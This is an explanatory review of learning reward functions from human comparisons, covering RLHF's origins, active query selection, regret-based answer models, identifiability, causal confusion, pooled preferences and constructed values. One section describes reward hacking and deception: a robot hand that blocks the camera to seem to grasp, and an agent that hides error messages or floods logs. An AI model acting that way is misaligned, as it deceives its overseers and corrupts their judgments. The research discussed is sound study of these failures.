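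Where a correct answer exists, developers now use a third signal, an automatic check. DeepSeek used all three signals to train R1 (2025). It first trained the model on a few thousand worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning with automatic checks on problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. It then fine-tuned the model on a large set of examples, mostly selected from the model's own output. A last round of reinforcement learning combined automatic checks with reward models trained on preferences. R1-Zero, a related model trained without the initial demonstrations, reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and switched between languages. In reasoning tasks, then, automatic checks have done more than comparisons to replace human demonstrations.

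### What RLHF kept from the shared method

The Sadigh method and RLHF both use pairwise comparisons, model the person's answer with a logistic function, and learn a reward function before optimising it. They differ in most other ways.

| | Sadigh and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Weighted sum of chosen features | Neural network | Neural network |
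| Record of uncertainty | Distribution over weights | Disagreement among three networks | None |
| Source of the options | An optimiser builds both trajectories | Clips of the agent's behaviour | The model's answers to one prompt |
| Whose preferences | One person's | Mostly contractors' | About 40 contractors', pooled |

The last row matters because Sadigh and colleagues wanted a car that drives the way its passenger likes, whereas a reward model trained on pooled judgments from many contractors learns something closer to their average preference.

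Lambert observes that the RLHF literature rarely mentions IRL, although learning a reward from behaviour is closely related to learning one from comparisons. He attributes the omission to how engineers arrived at a stable form of RLHF. His explanation fits the reference lists, since the people who built RLHF for language models were extending Christiano's method and had little need for the robotics literature on demonstrations.

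### Does choosing the questions still pay?

Christiano and colleagues chose their questions actively, using a simpler rule than volume removal or information gain. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. For example, a pair scores highly if the three models put the chance that a person prefers clip A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A pair for which all three predict 0.5 has the same average but scores zero. The rule therefore never favours two identical clips, whereas volume removal with the logistic function can.

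Yet the rule did not reliably beat random questions, and in tests with simulated answers it made performance worse on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and suggest choosing questions by the expected value of the information each would provide. They also had less to gain from better questions than a roboticist would. By their estimate, one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so halving the number of answers would have saved about $18.

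Information gain is hard to use with a neural network because it requires a probability distribution over all the network's weights. Even a simple bell-shaped distribution over 5,000 weights needs a table of 25 million entries to record how they vary together. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let the network vary in only 200 directions, which cuts the table to 40,000 entries. Their method, PreferenceEKF, usually finds these directions by training the network briefly on a small set of answers and recording how its weights change. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates the distribution after each new answer. The program then draws 100 networks from this distribution and uses them to find the question with the highest information gain.

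Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each. PreferenceEKF predicted preferences at least as well as four other ways of tracking a network's uncertainty, and it trained about five times faster than an ensemble of networks. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random questions under all five methods. Disagreement, the rule that Christiano and colleagues used, did worse than random questions under at least one method, which is consistent with the mixed results Christiano and colleagues got.

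Most of the answers in these experiments came from a program that followed the same logistic model the learner assumed, which made them easier to learn from. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik attributed this to differences between the annotators. Better predictions also made little difference to behaviour, since agents trained on the reward models from all the active methods performed about equally well. The networks were small, with two layers of 64 units in the main experiments, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of a large language model.

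Some evidence suggests that active selection can help at that scale. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pairs of answers to compare, and reached a given level of performance with far fewer comparisons than passive collection. But another model simulated the human raters, so how much time real raters would save remains unknown.

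## What do comparisons fail to reveal about what people value?

Much of the evidence for learning from comparisons comes from simulated users, who answer exactly as the learner's model predicts. Real people may judge a trajectory by something other than its total reward. They may also see only part of the trajectory, or have no settled preference until someone asks.

### People may not add up rewards

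Under the logistic answer model, a person compares the total reward of two trajectories. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also care about where a trajectory starts and ends. They imagine two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. One clip ends when the car is about to crash, and in the other the car escapes with only a scrape. The car that is about to crash has the higher total, because the scrape has already reduced the reward and the crash has not happened yet.

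Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which is how far a trajectory falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point. When actions have predictable results,

regret(ξ) = V(start) − [R(ξ) + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that anyone could still earn from a given state. Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a crash costs 100. The escaping car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. The other car started safe and can no longer avoid the wall, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100.

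To test this, the researchers taught people recruited online what each event in a simple delivery game was worth in dollars, and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57 per cent, averaged on a log scale, compared with 54 per cent for the summed-reward model and 50 per cent for guessing. With training sets of about 90 answers or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always led to it.

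So a wrong model of how people answer doesn't necessarily ruin the result, at least in a small game. The 2017 method also avoids part of the problem because its two trajectories start from the same state, so V(start) cancels out. V(end) does not cancel out, so a few seconds of driving that end in a dangerous position can still mislead the learner.

People may also overlook some of the features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it comes to her. The robot starts by learning from her demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the features she demonstrated well, forgets what it learned about those she neglected, and assumes that those irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. It then uses information gain to choose its questions, which directs them towards the neglected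 features. The robot can also tell her which feature it is unsure about and ask her to focus on it.

In simulations with a robot arm, the corrected starting estimate earned 13.0 per cent more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in one of the 20 configurations. In a study with 12 people, the corrected estimate and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and they worked better together. But the researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features and told participants which goals to pursue. The study therefore measured how well people convey an assigned goal, which is easier to check than whether their answers reflect their own values.

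The explanations also have a drawback. If a person considers only the distance to her body, her answers don't show how much distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance peaked after a few explained questions and then fell. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves.

### Several reward functions can fit the same answers

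Even unlimited data may not determine which reward function a person has. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which reward functions are consistent with each kind of data. A reward function is partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a set of functions but not to a single one. This is harmless if every function in the set leads to the same behaviour, as when they differ only in scale.

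Comparisons do well in this analysis partly because people make mistakes. Under the logistic model, if someone picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time, the reward gap is about 1 between A and B and about 2 between B and C, whereas the choices of someone who never makes a mistake reveal only the order. A robot may need the gaps, for instance to choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If C is worth 0, then B is worth 2 and A is worth 3, so the gamble averages 1.5 and B is better.

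Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every step the environment allows. Demonstrations determine less of the reward, so a reward learned from them can be essentially arbitrary in situations where a new environment responds differently to the robot's actions.

This result holds only if people's errors follow the logistic formula exactly and they compare stretches of different lengths. Practical systems usually show clips of equal length. Knox and colleagues point out that adding a constant to the reward for every step then changes none of the answers. It can still reverse the best behaviour. A robot that loses 1 point per step hurries to its goal, but if the learner adds 2 points per step, the robot gains 1 point per step and does best by never arriving. Giving every task a fixed length removes this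 problem, and the 2017 driving experiments used tasks of fixed length.

A reward model trained on limited data can also learn to reward features that coincide with preferred behaviour but don't cause the preference. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of several simulated tasks. In one task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The reward model predicted 92.8 per cent of unseen comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 1.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 97.0 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. The reward model scored the failing robot higher than the successful one.

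A feeding task shows how this can happen. In most of the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot earned reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. A program that knew the true reward had supplied the answers, so human error did not cause the problem.

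Removing irrelevant features generally helped, which favours the short, hand-written feature lists of the 2017 method. But a short list can omit something that matters. When Tien and colleagues removed the information about the food from the reward model's inputs, success at feeding fell from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. Another remedy, used by Christiano and colleagues, is to collect new comparisons as the robot's behaviour changes. This did not remove the problem in a preliminary test by Tien and colleagues.

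### People judge only what they can see

In 2017, Christiano and his collaborators used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. The evaluators reported their preferences correctly, but they were wrong about what the hand had done.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this kind of failure in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the rewards she expects given that belief. Standard RLHF then trains the system to do whatever looks best to her.

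One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 to the user and no attempt is worth 0. If she sees an error message, she scores the attempt −5. If the log is blank and she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure, she expects −0.5, so the agent gains by hiding its failures. If a more suspicious user doubts that a silent installation succeeded, the agent may instead learn to produce long logs that she would rather not read.

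Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They compare a system that is optimal by the person's judgement, but not by her true reward, with a truly optimal system that her judgement would not rank best. They prove that if what she sees depends predictably on what happens, the system that is optimal by her judgement must show at least one of these behaviours relative to the truly optimal one.

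The researchers propose including the person's beliefs in the model of how she answers. In four toy cases where standard RLHF failed, this produced the best behaviour in three, although they attribute one of those to luck. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned reward, provided that her answers would determine the reward if the assumed beliefs were correct. In practice, someone has to find out what each evaluator believes about events she didn't see. It may be simpler to show her more, and the researchers suggest combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones. Missing information matters less for the 2017 method than for agents that browse the web or run software, because a few seconds of simulated driving hide little from a viewer.

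### Pooled answers lose strength of preference

A reward model for a chatbot usually learns from many people at once. Suppose 60 per cent of them value three answers, A, B and C, at 10, 1 and 0, and the other 40 per cent value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Everyone chooses consistently, and each pair comes up equally often.

| Answer | Value to 60% | Value to 40% | Average value | Average chance of winning a comparison |
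|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A has by far the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But everyone prefers B to C, and 40 per cent of people prefer B to A, so B wins 70 per cent of its comparisons on average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks options by their average win rate, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The reward model would so rank B first. Without C, it would rank A first, so the ranking of A and B depends on which other options people compared them with.

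The logistic model can infer how strongly one person prefers an option from their hesitation, but pooling different people's answers makes this unreliable. When A beats B 60 to 40, the model infers a small difference in reward, as if everyone were unsure, but in the example nobody is unsure and most people think A is far better. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most would rather not read about grants for low-income students, and their mild preference outweighs the minority's strong need.

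Pooling does not always distort the ranking. If people's values differ from the average the way random noise would, with the same pattern for every option, the Borda count ranks the options by average value. The Borda count also gives less weight to extreme views, which may be desirable if a few people hold dangerous ones. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons alone.

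Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, which shows where people or instructions disagree. They tried it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. A model that scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range did so for 13.4 per cent, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. Using the low score makes the system more cautious where raters disagree, but it does not reveal how much each group cares.

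The car in Sadigh et al. (2017) learns from one passenger, so disagreement between people doesn't arise. For systems that serve many people, numerical ratings would preserve how strongly each person prefers an option, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on people's true values recovers the average. But ratings would bring back the difficulties with scores that led Sadigh et al. to use comparisons.

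### A preference may not express a value

All these repairs assume that the person has a reward function to find. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that a preference only ranks two options and doesn't include the reasons for the ranking. A reader may prefer one chatbot answer because it is honest, kind or short. Without knowing which, a learner cannot tell what she would want when honesty and kindness conflict.

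A person may also have no preference to report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy while facing a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal. A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it always makes one option better or the two equal. Letting people decline to answer helps only a little. Knox and colleagues offered a "can't tell" button but left those answers out of their data.

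Sometimes a question helps create the preference it is meant to measure. In 1971, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic reported experiments with two kinds of bet, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If both answers came from a settled ranking, they should have agreed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite later work by the same psychologists when they argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values.

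Robotics studies contain weaker hints of the same thing. Basu, Singhal and Dragan found that people's choices fitted the answer model better when people also had to name the feature behind each choice. Merker and colleagues deliberately directed people's attention to one feature. Both techniques may help people express what they already want, but they may also change what people want at that moment. More consistent answers do not show which happened.

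*Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to systems that interact with people over time. If a system influences what its users want, their satisfaction cannot show whether it served them or changed their wants. The argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how often such influence occurs.

The best defence of the 2017 method is its narrow scope. Its features can stand for reasons, such as safety or speed, and a passenger has to accept a trade-off between them because the car can drive in only one way at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. They object to using it for a general assistant. They would instead have the people affected agree on standards for a good assistant, and align the assistant with those. But reaching that agreement would also require asking people for their judgements, and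 the wording of the questions could influence those too.

### Demonstrations are choices too

Defenders of comparisons can reply that the same doubts apply to demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that the noisy-demonstrator formula describes both, because a comparison is a choice between two trajectories and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced. It also describes switching a robot off, which is a choice between stopping it and letting it continue.

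Under the formula, comparisons also have an advantage, because the learner knows exactly which two options the person had. It has to guess the options behind a demonstration, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward. For example, if a keyboard cannot move a robot arm smoothly, a learner that assumes it can will conclude that the person chose not to move the arm smoothly.

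Most of the objections therefore apply to demonstrations as well. Demonstrators neglect features, a problem Merker and colleagues set out to fix, and the students in the driving simulator drove in ways they did not want a car to copy. Programs that imitate demonstrations can also mistake coincidences for causes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize both IRL and RLHF. Demonstrations are also worse than comparisons, in theory, on identifiability.

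Other objections apply more strongly to comparisons than to demonstrations. Comparing clips of equal length can't reveal a constant reward per step, because it adds the same amount to both clips. When different people's comparisons are pooled by Borda count, the ranking depends on which options they happened to compare. Neither pooled comparisons nor pooled demonstrations reveal how much each person cares. If people see only part of what a machine does, judging it by comparisons or ratings is risky because the machine can gain by looking better than it is. A demonstrator may also misunderstand her situation, but a robot that copies her gains nothing by deceiving her.

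In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no kind of behaviour, comparisons included, is enough by itself to separate what a person wants from how well she pursues it. In the logistic model, a person with weights w who tends to pick the trajectory she prefers gives the same answers as a person with weights −w who tends to pick the one she likes less. Asking more questions cannot tell them apart, and neither can a preference for simpler explanations. The learner infers w rather than −w only because its designer assumed that people usually choose what they want.

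That assumption is reasonable for someone choosing between two ways to change lanes. It is harder to specify one that covers the systematic mistakes people make in difficult judgements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people use limited time and attention sensibly. A learner can then give more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer. They say this may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, but they do not prove that it does.
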